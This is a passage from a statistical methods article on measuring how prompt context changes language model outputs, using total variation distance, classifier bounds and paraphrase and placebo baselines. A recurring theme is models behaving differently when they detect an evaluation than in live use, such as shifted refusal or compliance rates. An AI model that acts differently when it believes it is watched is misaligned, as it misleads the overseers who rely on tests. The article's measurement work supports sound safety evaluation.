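| Same responses, scored in batches of 256 | 0.363 |
| Same responses, scored in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 |

The last two rows aren't strictly TV distances, because the responses came from the original batches and only the scoring changed. Price and colleagues conclude that anyone publishing a distance should also report the response length, truncation and serving conditions.

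The prompt may matter because some texts are more predictable than others. The sampled tokens had an average probability of 0.70 for the coding prompt and 0.54 for the story. The engines disagreed less on tokens with higher probabilities, and for tokens of equal probability they disagreed by about the same amount on both prompts. This pattern was observed on only two prompts and is not an established mechanism. If changes of context behave similarly, open-ended items will tend to show larger TVs than items with predictable answers, even if the context matters no more for them.

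Two copies of the same model differed by more than half of the maximum TV. This result is a reason for caution in interpreting large TV values, even in a study that runs both contexts on one engine.

### Guessing the context from the response

If the interface returns only complete responses, estimating TV directly is impractical. Long responses almost never repeat, so the plug-in estimate is close to 1 even for two batches from the same prompt. Price and colleagues cite a result that testing whether strings of $n$ bits come from a particular known distribution takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ sampled strings in the worst case.

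A classifier that guesses which context a response came from can at least give a lower bound. Suppose half the responses come from each context, and let $S$ be the set of responses for which the classifier guesses A. It is right when a response from A is in $S$ or a response from B isn't:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 P_A(S) + \tfrac12\big(1-P_B(S)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(P_A(S)-P_B(S)\big)$$

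The difference in the last bracket is the gap for one event, and TV is the largest such gap. Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 2\times\text{accuracy} - 1$$

An accuracy of 65% implies a TV of at least 0.30. In the running example, guessing A for every refusal and B for everything else is right 62.5% of the time, which gives a lower bound of 0.25. This equals the exact TV over the three labels.

The best possible classifier picks whichever context gives the response the higher probability. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) prove this in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* for the task of telling human text from machine text. The bound computed from this classifier's accuracy equals the true TV. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* that the bound from any other classifier is too low by twice the difference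 in accuracy between that classifier and the best one. If the best classifier would be right 80% of the time and the one in use is right 70% of the time, the bound is 0.40 and the true TV is 0.60.

If one context supplies more responses than the other, overall accuracy is misleading. For example, when 80% of the responses come from A, a classifier that always guesses A is right 80% of the time. To avoid this problem, Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, add the accuracy on A's responses to the accuracy on B's and subtract 1. The classifier that always guesses A then scores $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$.

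### Held-out data and confidence bounds

A flexible classifier can memorise its training responses and sort them perfectly by context even if the context has no effect. The bound is therefore valid only for accuracy on responses the classifier wasn't trained on. With little data, the analyst can hold out one response at a time. For example, Hashimoto and colleagues classify each text by the labels of its 16 nearest neighbours among all the others. To learn whether a difference carries over to new tasks, the analyst should put all the responses to an item in either the training set or the test set. A language model that reads a response and guesses the context needs no training data, so every response counts as held out unless someone has adjusted the model's instructions to fit those responses.

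Held-out accuracy is still an estimate from a finite sample. Michel and Näf subtract a margin for this. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the observed accuracies on $n_A$ and $n_B$ held-out responses. With about 95% confidence in large samples, the true TV is at least

$$a_A + a_B - 1 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{a_A(1-a_A)}{n_A}+\frac{a_B(1-a_B)}{n_B}}$$

If the classifier is right on 65% of 200 responses from each context, the confidence bound is 0.22 instead of 0.30. With 20 responses from each, the bound is only 0.05. For the refusal rule in the running example, the bound is just below zero, so those 40 responses aren't enough to show a difference. The formula assumes independent responses, so a study with several responses per item needs an item-level standard error.

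Most classifiers produce a probability that the output came from B and guess B when it is above 0.5, but this cut-off can hide a rare difference. Michel and Näf simulated two distributions that were identical except that 1% of the second came from a shifted source, which makes the true TV just under 0.01. They applied a trained classifier to 10,000 points from each. At a cut-off of 0.5, it did no better than chance ($p = 0.65$). At 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the second distribution and 13 from the first ($p = 0.0009$). A test label that changes one response in 100 could go unnoticed for the same reason. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best one inflates the bound, so the analyst should choose the cut-off on separate data or use Michel and Näf's adaptive version, which accounts for the search.

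### Why failed guesses don't show similarity

A classifier with 50% accuracy gives a lower bound of zero on the total variation distance, which holds for any two distributions. The model's outputs may be similar in the two contexts, or the classifier may be using the wrong features.

Hashimoto and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on the same texts depended heavily on which features it used. They compared 100 headlines written by people with 100 generated by a model at temperature 0.7. A classifier given only crowdworkers' ratings of how typical each headline was had an accuracy of 54%, which implies a TV of at least 0.08. Adding the model's log probability per word raised the accuracy to 87% and the lower bound to 0.74. The ratings captured the quality of each headline but not the model's lack of variety. These figures are point estimates without a confidence margin.

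Token order can matter too. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (Akrout and Wilson, 2026) treats the embeddings of successive tokens as the path of a randomly disturbed linear system. In this simplified model, two systems can have very different dynamics while the distributions of their individual points are almost identical. A classifier that ignores token order then does hardly better than chance.

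High accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because a response with remarks that echo its context is trivial to classify. Repeating the classification on copies with those remarks deleted, as suggested earlier for embeddings, shows how much of the accuracy depends on them.

### Saturation with length

Small differences in token probabilities add up over a long response until TV is close to 1. Suppose each token is an independent choice between two words, and changing the context moves the probability of one of them from 0.50 to 0.55.

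| Tokens | TV | Accuracy of the best classifier | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 56% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 64% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 94% | 5.0 |

For 1,000-token responses, the event whose probability differs most between the two contexts is that the response uses the favoured word at least 526 times. Its probability is about 0.05 in one context and 0.94 in the other, so the TV is about 0.89, but few people would call a slight preference for one word a change in behaviour.

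Tokens in real text aren't independent, so the exact numbers don't apply to it. But in Akrout and Wilson's model, the probability of misclassifying a sequence also falls exponentially with its length. The distance between vLLM and SGLang grew with length too, from 0.541 after 500 tokens to 0.677 after 2,000 in a separate run. Memory limits had changed SGLang's batches in that run, which probably contributed to both values.

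For long responses, TV over behavioural categories is often more informative than TV over whole texts. If TV is 0.90 over whole texts but 0.02 over refusal, compliance and questions, the context changed the text a lot but barely changed how often the model refuses, complies or asks a question. TV over categories is also easier to estimate because it needs only labels, but it doesn't measure changes in behaviour outside the chosen categories.

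An analyst who has token probabilities can also plot TV against the number of tokens. The first 20 tokens of a response sampled in A are a valid sample of 20-token openings in A, so one set of scored responses gives the TV at every length. A curve that jumps at the start and then stays flat suggests that the context affects an early decision, such as whether to refuse. A steady rise suggests a difference in style throughout the text. If two comparisons both have TVs near 1, KL is better for ranking them because it keeps growing after TV levels off.

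### Pinsker's inequality

TV has no chain rule, so it can't be added up token by token like KL. *Pinsker's inequality* nevertheless gives an upper bound on TV from a KL value in nats:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

In the running example, KL is 0.132 nats, so TV can be at most 0.257. The true TV is 0.25, so the bound is unusually tight. In the file-deletion example, the smaller of the two KL values is 0.020 nats, which gives a bound of 0.10, five times the true TV.

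The inequality is mostly useful when KL is very small. A KL of 0.0008 nats guarantees that no rate differs by more than 2 percentage points between the contexts. Above 2 nats, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. At 0.01 nats per token, a response reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens.

A large KL doesn't imply a large TV. If the model takes some action in 0.1% of responses in A and can never take it in B, but its responses are otherwise the same, then $\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)$ is infinite and TV is 0.001.

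### A bound from what the context reveals

We can also put an upper bound on TV without looking at any outputs, because a model can't respond to a difference it can't observe. Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes this precise in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, where the two contexts are evaluation and deployment. Let $R$ be the context, chosen by a fair coin toss, and let $Z$ be everything the model observes. The *mutual information* $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the observations reveal about the context. It is 0 if they reveal nothing and $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, if they identify the context with certainty.

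The response depends on the context only through $Z$, so by the data-processing inequality it can't carry more information about the context than $Z$ does. With a fair coin, the information in the response equals the JSD between the two output distributions, so the JSD is at most $I(Z;R)$. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each distribution's KL from their average shows that TV is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JSD}}$. Together these steps give

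$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

If an explicit label identifies the context with certainty, the right-hand side of the bound is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.69} \approx 1.18$, which places no limit on the TV because TV never exceeds 1. The bound becomes useful when a test closely resembles live use. For example, if the only clue is a formatting detail that points to the right context 65% of the time, it carries 0.046 nats of information, and the TV between the outputs is at most about 0.30.

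Applying the data-processing inequality directly to TV is simpler and never gives a weaker bound. The TV between the outputs can't exceed the TV between the observations, which is exactly 0.30 in this example. Both approaches require showing that the model has no better clue to the context, and a classifier's failure to tell the prompts apart doesn't show this.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a similar bound from how much information the model's internal representations contain about the context. To estimate this amount, Santos-Grueiro trains *probes*, which are small classifiers that take the representations as input. Santos-Grueiro cautions that a failed probe shows only that this kind of probe can't easily extract the information, not that the information is absent.

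## Paraphrases as a baseline for context effects

The measures described so far can show that a model's outputs differ between two prompts, but not which part of the change caused the difference. Changing the context also changes the prompt's wording, and often its length and format, all of which affect the outputs. Resampling can't measure the size of these effects because it leaves the prompt unchanged.

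For example, suppose context A opens with "This conversation is part of a safety evaluation" and context B with "You are talking to a live user". The lines also differ in wording, since the first mentions safety and the second addresses the model directly. Either difference could change the refusal rate even if the model's behavior doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

Nayan and colleagues ran byte-identical harmless prompts through their pipeline twice, and the compliance rates of the two runs differed by 0.14 percentage points on average. They conclude that the much larger differences between their framings are genuine framing effects. The control rules out noise in the pipeline, but it can't separate the effect of a framing's meaning from the effect of its wording. Another experiment in the same paper shows that wording alone can change the results. When the researchers asked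 models whether they were under developer oversight, then asked again in neutral paraphrases, accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models, and the paraphrases shifted different models in opposite directions.

Yang and colleagues connect the problem to a condition in causal inference called *treatment variation irrelevance*. A treatment has one well-defined effect only if every version produces the same outcome. A change of context has many versions, one for each way of wording it, so "the effect of the test label" has no single value if the wordings give different results. An experimenter can define the change so narrowly that only one version remains, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect over versions. Yang and colleagues take the last approach, estimating an average, and ask how much of the effect would appear after any harmless edit to the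 text.

### Comparing the context change with a rewording

The comparison needs three versions of each item:

1. The original prompt in context A.
2. The same prompt with the context changed to B.
3. A rewording of the original that keeps its meaning and its context, and changes about as many tokens as the change of context did.

The analyst measures the distance from the first version to the second and from the first to the third, which is the rewording. The distance to the rewording is the *paraphrase baseline*, and the analyst tests whether the other distance is larger on average. If all three versions have the same number of responses, resampling noise inflates both distances by similar amounts, so it mostly cancels in the comparison.

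Yang and colleagues compared gender swaps with paraphrases on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, after removing those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They swapped every gendered word in each question and, separately, had GPT-5.2 reword one randomly chosen sentence. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and to 14.1% after the rewording ($p = 0.27$). Because the two rates are so close, the 14.9% is not strong evidence that the model uses gender in its diagnoses.

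A 70-billion-parameter model, by contrast, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a small but statistically significant difference ($p = 0.038$). The larger model changed its answers less often after both edits, which made the difference between them easier to detect.

### Matching the size of the edit

A paraphrase that changes half the prompt isn't a fair baseline for a one-word change of context, because heavier rewording can flip more of the model's answers. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions at five levels, changing from 5% to 60% of the tokens, and asked Llama-3.1-8B three yes-or-no questions about each patient. As the paraphrases changed more tokens, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should visit a clinic. It stayed flat on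 whether to order tests or a referral, because the model almost always answered yes.

They therefore match each paraphrase in size to the edit it is compared with. The size of an edit is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 gets up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of the target size, with feedback after each. If none succeeds, the researchers keep the closest attempt that doesn't exceed the target.

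This works well for small edits. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matched paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". For targets at or below 5%, 153 of 157 paraphrases were within the tolerance. For targets above 20%, only 43 of 196 were within it, and all the others changed too few tokens. A paraphrase that changes too few tokens makes the targeted edit's effect look larger than it is, so these misses could contribute to a positive result but can't explain a null one.

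Edits of the same size can still differ in position and kind. Changing a line at the top of a prompt may affect a model more than an edit of the same size in the middle of a paragraph, and swapping in a synonym is a milder change than adding a new sentence. When the context is on its own line, rewording that line matches the change of context more closely than rewording the task below it.

### The MedPerturb experiment

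Gourabathina and colleagues built the MedPerturb dataset to test how clinical models react to changes that shouldn't affect treatment. They reported that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the study with the paraphrase baseline, using 100 patient descriptions, the three questions above and two Llama models. They tested four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations.

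They measured each effect in five ways: the flip rate, JSD, KL, mutual information and the phi coefficient. The last two measure how closely the answers to the original and edited prompts agree over the whole dataset. Of the 120 tests, only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five were for colourful language on the smaller model, where it changed the answer to the home-care question 17 percentage points more often than matched paraphrases did.

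A separate analysis compared the same edits with resampling noise, using a permutation test on ten responses to each prompt. The table shows the number of questions, out of three, on which each edit had a significant effect. In the paraphrase columns, a question counts if any of the five measures was significant.

| Edit | 8B, against resampling | 8B, against paraphrases | 70B, against resampling | 70B, against paraphrases |
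|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gender removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain phrases | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Colourful language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a difference larger than resampling noise, but only 2 of those 14 showed one larger than the paraphrases produced. A study that controlled only for resampling would have reported 14 effects instead of 2.

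However, the two analyses differ in more than their baselines. The resampling test used ten sampled answers per prompt, while the paraphrase test used exact token probabilities or a majority vote of three answers. The tests also address different questions, and it is easier to show that two sets of answers differ at all than to show that one difference is larger than another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both points but don't try to estimate how much of the drop from 14 to 2 comes from the baseline.

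### Can the test find real effects?

A test that rejects almost everything might be too strict, so Yang and colleagues ran two controls. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed its answer 87% of the time and the 70B model 96% of the time, which is 84 and 96 points more often than after a paraphrase. The effect was significant on all five measures for both models. For the negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. On the 8B model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the p-value for KL was just under the 5% threshold ($p = 0.046$).

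These controls cover only a huge effect and an effect of about zero, so the researchers simulated effects in between. They took a model's real log-odds of answering yes to each question, added random noise to represent rewording, and added extra noise for the targeted edit. JSD and KL usually detected a moderate extra effect. The flip rate, mutual information and phi hardly ever did, with detection rates close to the 5% expected by chance. On the question that the 8B model answered with yes for 99 of 100 patients, mutual information and phi never detected anything. When there was no extra effect, the tests gave false alarms 4.3% of the time on average and at most 7.5% of the time.

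Yang and colleagues conclude that a study should use JSD or KL on individual items as its main evidence. Much of the advantage of JSD and KL probably comes from better data, because in the simulations they received exact probabilities while the other measures received one sampled answer per prompt. An experimenter who has only sampled text has to estimate each item's distribution from repeated responses and gets less statistical power. The method also needs single-token answers, and they say that next-token probabilities aren't meaningful for open-ended responses. A study of refusals in free text would have to use labels or embedding distances in the same three-version design.

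### Consistent shifts and erratic ones

Suppose a test label raises the refusal probability by 0.05 on every item, while a paraphrase raises it by 0.05 on half the items and lowers it by 0.05 on the other half. An unsigned measure will give nearly the same value for both, so a test of whether the label has a larger effect than the paraphrase won't detect a difference, even though the label raises the overall refusal rate by 5 percentage points and the paraphrase doesn't change it. The simulations don't cover this case, because their extra effect has a random sign on each item.

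Paraphrase-like edits often cancel out in this way. In *perturber*, a paper on a tool that makes small controlled edits to prompts, Tran (2026) replaced words in science questions with words that people easily confuse with them. Around fifty answers changed on each model tested, but overall accuracy barely changed.

Yang and colleagues' answer is a signed regression, which they apply to Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, and recorded the log-odds of "professor". Let $\Delta_i$ be the log-odds after swapping the gender in biography $i$ minus the log-odds after a matched paraphrase, and let $d_i$ be $+1$ if the swap made the person female and $-1$ if it made the person male. The regression is

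$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

With equal numbers of swaps in each direction, the estimate of $\beta$ is half the difference between the average $\Delta$ for swaps to female and the average $\Delta$ for swaps to male. The subtraction cancels any shift that both kinds of swap share, such as the effect of editing the text at all.

The estimate was −0.52 for the 8B model and −0.49 for the 32B model, so making a person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. Both estimates were highly significant. For the 32B model, swapping gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, because the log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for the 8B model wasn't significant ($p = 0.09$), but the regression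 estimate was still clearly significant.

A context comparison can use the same design by starting half the items in the test context and half in the live-use context, then editing each item into the other context. But the regression removes only the shifts that both directions share. If the test label contains a word that provokes refusals, that word will consistently raise refusals in the test context and look like an effect of testing. Researchers can detect this problem only by trying other wordings of the label.

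Using a signed test could matter a lot for DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. Yang and colleagues compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles that each differed from his in gender, race or age. On Llama-3.1-70B, changing the person's race to Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability of 50% to 73%. But none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than matched paraphrases on either Llama model. The smallest p-value was 0.007, above the corrected threshold of about 0.0036.

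The tests on DiscrimEval were all unsigned. Yang and colleagues explain that the regression applies less directly there because every profile is compared with a single reference and no edit runs in the opposite direction. They could still have run a paired test of the signed difference between each profile and its paraphrase. The published result shows that the effects of the demographic changes weren't detectably larger than those of paraphrasing, but they may have been more consistent.

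The effects of paraphrasing don't always average out, however. Yang and colleagues replicated Q-Pain, a study of racial bias in decisions about pain treatment, and found that paraphrasing changed GPT-2 Large's average probability of refusing treatment. The change was significant at the 5% level in all 28 comparisons, and in 18 after correction. Adding the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed." changed the average significantly for all eight demographic groups. A signed effect therefore needs a baseline too, particularly when one model writes every paraphrase in the same style.

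### How to read a null result

An effect may be real even if it doesn't exceed the paraphrase baseline. In the MedQA comparison, the gender swap flipped 0.8 points more answers than the paraphrase. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a 95% interval for the excess runs from roughly −1.8 to 3.4 points. The data are compatible with gender having no effect, and also with it accounting for more than a fifth of the flips. The MedPerturb results are weaker still, because with 100 patients one changed answer moves the flip rate by a point.

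The baseline can also be too high. Suppose a change of context shifts the log-odds of refusal on each item by two independent amounts, one from the new wording (standard deviation 0.4) and one from the context itself (0.3). The total shift has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$. If a paraphrase has the same wording effect and preserves the meaning, its shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, so a large enough study would detect the difference. But if the paraphrase also alters the meaning slightly, and this adds an independent shift with a standard deviation of 0.3, its total is also 0.5 and the comparison no longer shows the context effect.

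Yang and colleagues accept this objection. They write that no rewording of a patient description is guaranteed to keep its meaning, because even small changes can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. This makes their tests conservative, so they ask readers to take a null result as a failure to distinguish the effect from the baseline, not necessarily as evidence that the effect is absent. The distinction matters for safety tests. If a refusal rate drops by 10 points in live use, finding that some paraphrases lower it as much affects how we explain the drop, but the drop is still a problem.

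Context effects can also be well above the paraphrase baseline. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), models chose between pairs of countries on traits such as "better vibes" or life expectancy while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. On Llama-3.3-70B, changing the writing task significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), compared with 3 of 30 (10%) for paraphrases and 8 of 150 (5%) for changes of temperature. Counts of significant results are a rough way to compare effect sizes, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to wording alone.

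### Neutral contexts and irrelevant sentences

Instead of rewording the prompt, many studies add a control condition with a neutral context, as in Burnat and Davidson's pilot. This helps to show which of two contexts departs from the model's usual behaviour. But leaving out the context can also affect a model's output. Trhlik and colleagues found that their prompt without a writing task was not a neutral midpoint. With that prompt, all five of their models wrote in a formal, essay-like style and ranked countries of the Global North higher than they did on average across contexts.

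Nayan and colleagues' data show that a bare prompt can be misleading as the only control. Over 35 models, the average compliance rate with harmful requests was 18.0% for the unframed prompts, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Comparing only the first two would suggest that testing lowers compliance by 4.8 points, but describing the situation as real lowered it by 1 point more. Two other framings left the rate at 18.1%, so not every added line lowers compliance. Perhaps both of the effective lines suggested that the response would have consequences.

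Adding an irrelevant sentence is an even simpler control. In the MedPerturb experiment, Yang and colleagues put "A family member came with me to the appointment." before the patient's description. Colourful language changed answers to the home-care question more often than this sentence did, by 26 percentage points on the 8B model and 10 on the 70B model. It changed them more often than matched paraphrases did by 17 and 2 points. An added sentence is a weak control for an edit that rewrites most of the text, but a reasonable one when the context change is a single added line of about the same length.

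### Placebos that keep part of the context

A *placebo* edit keeps everything about the context change except the factor under study. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) uses several placebos to study conformity, in which a model gives up a correct answer after seeing others endorse a wrong one. Six open models answered multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, read a block of inserted text, and answered again at temperature 0. The table shows how often they abandoned a correct answer.

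| Text between the two answers | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as "Please review the question carefully." | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is X", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same claim from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same claim from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

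The estimated effect of the expert panel depends on the control. The panel adds 69.1 points compared with a request to double-check and 59.7 compared with six neutral lines, but only 12.9 compared with the same wrong answer attributed to no one. Attributing the answer to numbered people had a smaller effect than attributing it to no one. Most of the apparent deference to others therefore comes from the repeated answer.

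The neutral reminders also nearly doubled the rate for the plain request, although they contain no information about the answer. The wording of the repeated claim mattered much less. When Hu and Qu phrased each of the six lines differently, the models abandoned 65.9% of their correct answers, almost the same as with identical lines. Testing only paraphrases would have shown that the effect doesn't depend on exact wording, but not that it hardly depends on whether the claim has a speaker.

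Placebos can also introduce new meanings. In another experiment, on two of the models, Hu and Qu attributed the same six claims to various sources. The models abandoned between 85% and 99% of their correct answers when the source was a person, a database, an expert or a retrieved reference, and 52% when Hu and Qu labelled the text an unrelated random string. That last label gives the model a reason to ignore the claim, so it isn't neutral. The study tested small models of up to 9 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When Hu and Qu hid the answer options, the panel's advantage over no speaker shrank to 2.1 points.

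Similar controls for a test label might include a line of equal length about an unrelated fact, a line that mentions safety but no test, and a line that mentions a test of something other than the model, such as the website's loading speed. If the third line changes the refusal rate as much as the real label does, the word "test" is probably enough to cause the effect.

When the two contexts also differ in format, the experimenter can vary format and context separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this with four kinds of prompt, which combine a test or live-use purpose with a benchmark-like or casual format (*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies a model's internal signals, but the design carries over to outputs). Suppose the refusal rates are:

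| | Test | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Casual format | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A study that compared benchmark-style tests with casual live use would find a gap of 0.25, of which only 0.05 comes from the context. Nayan and colleagues used the paper's prompts to check models that had seemed able to recognise test transcripts. Two models' AUCs fell from 0.68 and 0.64 to about 0.5, or chance, because the models had relied on the format. But the paper took its casual tests and live-use prompts from different datasets. Researchers comparing contexts should write all four versions of every item, so that the task stays the same.

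### Checking that a paraphrase is equivalent

Language models write most of the paraphrases in these studies, and the paraphrases often change more than the wording. Subasic and colleagues examined their generated paraphrases of judge prompts and found differences in the role given to the judge ("You are an expert evaluator" versus "You evaluate"), how strictly the prompt specified the output format, and how much explanation came before the task. In a study of context effects, a new role or a stricter format could itself make the prompt look like a test.

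A common way to check that a paraphrase preserves meaning is to require a high cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two prompts. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025), a study of bias across languages, reports average similarities of 0.85 to 0.95 and concludes that its paraphrases preserve the meaning very well. But high similarity is weak evidence of this, because prompts with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings.

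Tran uses a judge model to decide whether two texts mean the same, and edit distance to confirm that the text changed. Embedding similarity adds little because it tends to agree with the judge (a rank correlation of 0.57), whereas edit distance is more independent of it (−0.37). Tran also tested the judge on edits meant to change the content. It accepted 15% of those, compared with 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning. It accepted every layout change and 74% of changes to individual words. It rejected most edits that added a persona or an emotional remark, which Tran considers reasonable because they change the message. Such edits would also be a poor baseline for a context effect for the same reason.

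A paraphrase can keep a prompt's meaning and still hint at one of the contexts, which makes it a poor baseline. For example, if one context is an exam, rewording "Answer this question" as "Answer this exam question" would introduce that context into the baseline. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) automatically scans every user message for words tied to a particular group of tools, so that the message doesn't hint at which group is currently reliable. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), which has models forecast events that have already happened, rejects any paraphrase that gives away the outcome. It also requires the paraphrases to differ from one another, since five near-copies of a sentence provide hardly more information than one.

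A reasonable way to check the paraphrases in a context study is to have a judge compare each one with the original, search each one for words about testing or deployment, and have a person read a sample without knowing the results. The analyst can then recompute the baseline using only the paraphrases that passed most clearly. If the baseline drops a lot, changes of meaning probably inflated it, and any null result based on the full set is doubtful.

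### How many wordings are needed

A single paraphrase can give an unrepresentative baseline. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of how novel a model's outputs are, compares its standard prompt with five handwritten alternatives. The model with the largest changes, Mistral Large 4, had a mean score of 5.16 with the standard prompt and 5.27, 6.27, 7.40, 7.67 and 7.97 with the alternatives. A baseline from just one alternative would have been between 0.11 and 2.81, depending on which one was used. The standard prompt also gave the lowest score, so the choice of original matters as much as the choice of paraphrase.

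*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that the share of questions with one consistent answer keeps falling as paraphrases are added, up to five. This doesn't show how many paraphrases are enough, because each new one can add a different answer but can't remove an earlier one, so the share can never rise. An average is more informative. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) repeatedly draws sets of paraphrases of each size from a pool written by three different models, and plots the average result against set size. A context study can do the same and check how much its estimate varies between draws. Using several models to write the pool also reduces the influence of any one model's style. A finite pool still covers only some of the possible wordings, a limitation that *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports for its own results.

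The number of wordings matters most for the line that sets the context. If each item has its own paraphrase, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the peculiarities of single paraphrases largely average out over many items. But studies often put the same context line in front of every item, and then a peculiarity of that line affects all the items at once. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the average refusal rate across possible wordings of the line, and let $m$ be the number of wordings in each context. Even with unlimited items and responses, the difference between the contexts has a standard error of

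$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

The experimenter can also run a permutation test that treats each wording as one observation. They average the refusal rate over all items for each of the $2m$ wordings, then reshuffle which wordings belong to which context. With few wordings, there are too few possible arrangements to produce a small p-value. The table uses $\tau = 5$ percentage points.

| Wordings per context | Standard error (points) | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
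|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

With one wording per context, no amount of data can separate the effect of the context from the effect of its wording. At least four wordings per context are needed for a significant result at the 5% level, and with four, the result is significant only if every wording in one context gives a higher refusal rate than every wording in the other. With the same $\tau$, even ten wordings per context would detect an effect of 5 points only about 60% of the time. When the effect is that small, adding wordings is a better use of effort than adding items.

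## Expressing a context effect relative to its baseline

A gap of 10 percentage points between refusal rates in two contexts is striking if rewording the prompt moves the rate by 1 point, but not if rewording moves it by 15. Many studies therefore report a *normalised effect*, the context effect relative to a baseline such as the variation from rewording. The common ways of calculating it can give very different impressions of the same data.

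### Eight wordings of one item

Suppose the experimenter adds three more wordings in each context to the running example and samples 20 responses to each wording. The refusal rates are:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.575 |
| Context B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.350 |

The context gap is $0.575 - 0.350 = 0.225$. The baseline is the average absolute gap between pairs of wordings of the same context. Each context has six such pairs, and the average over all twelve is 0.108.

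Every wording in A has a higher refusal rate than every wording in B, so the permutation test on wordings gives its smallest possible two-sided p-value, 2/70 or 0.029. This is reasonable evidence of a context effect on this item, and the test doesn't require normalisation.

The table shows five ways to express the size of the effect. $D$ is the context gap, $W$ the mean paraphrase gap and $s_w$ the standard deviation of the rates within a context. The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances due to context, wording and sampling.

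| Form | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Excess over baseline | $D - W$ | 0.117 |
| Ratio to baseline | $D / W$ | 2.1 |
| Standardised difference | $D / s_w$ | 2.5 |
| Rank | Share of paraphrase gaps below $D$ | 11 of 12 |
| Share of variance | $\sigma_C^2 / (\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_W^2 + \sigma_S^2)$ | 9% |

Readers would probably think the context hardly mattered if they saw only the 9%, and that it mattered a lot if they saw only the 2.5.

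### The ratio and the excess

Random sampling alone would produce a baseline as large as the observed 0.108. With 20 responses per wording, two wordings with the same true refusal rate would differ by about 0.12 on average. The ratio of 2.1 therefore doesn't show that changing the context matters about twice as much as rewording the prompt.

To estimate the effect of wording itself, we subtract the variance expected from sampling from the variance of the observed rates:

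$$\hat\sigma_W^2 = 0.0079 - 0.0121 = -0.0042$$

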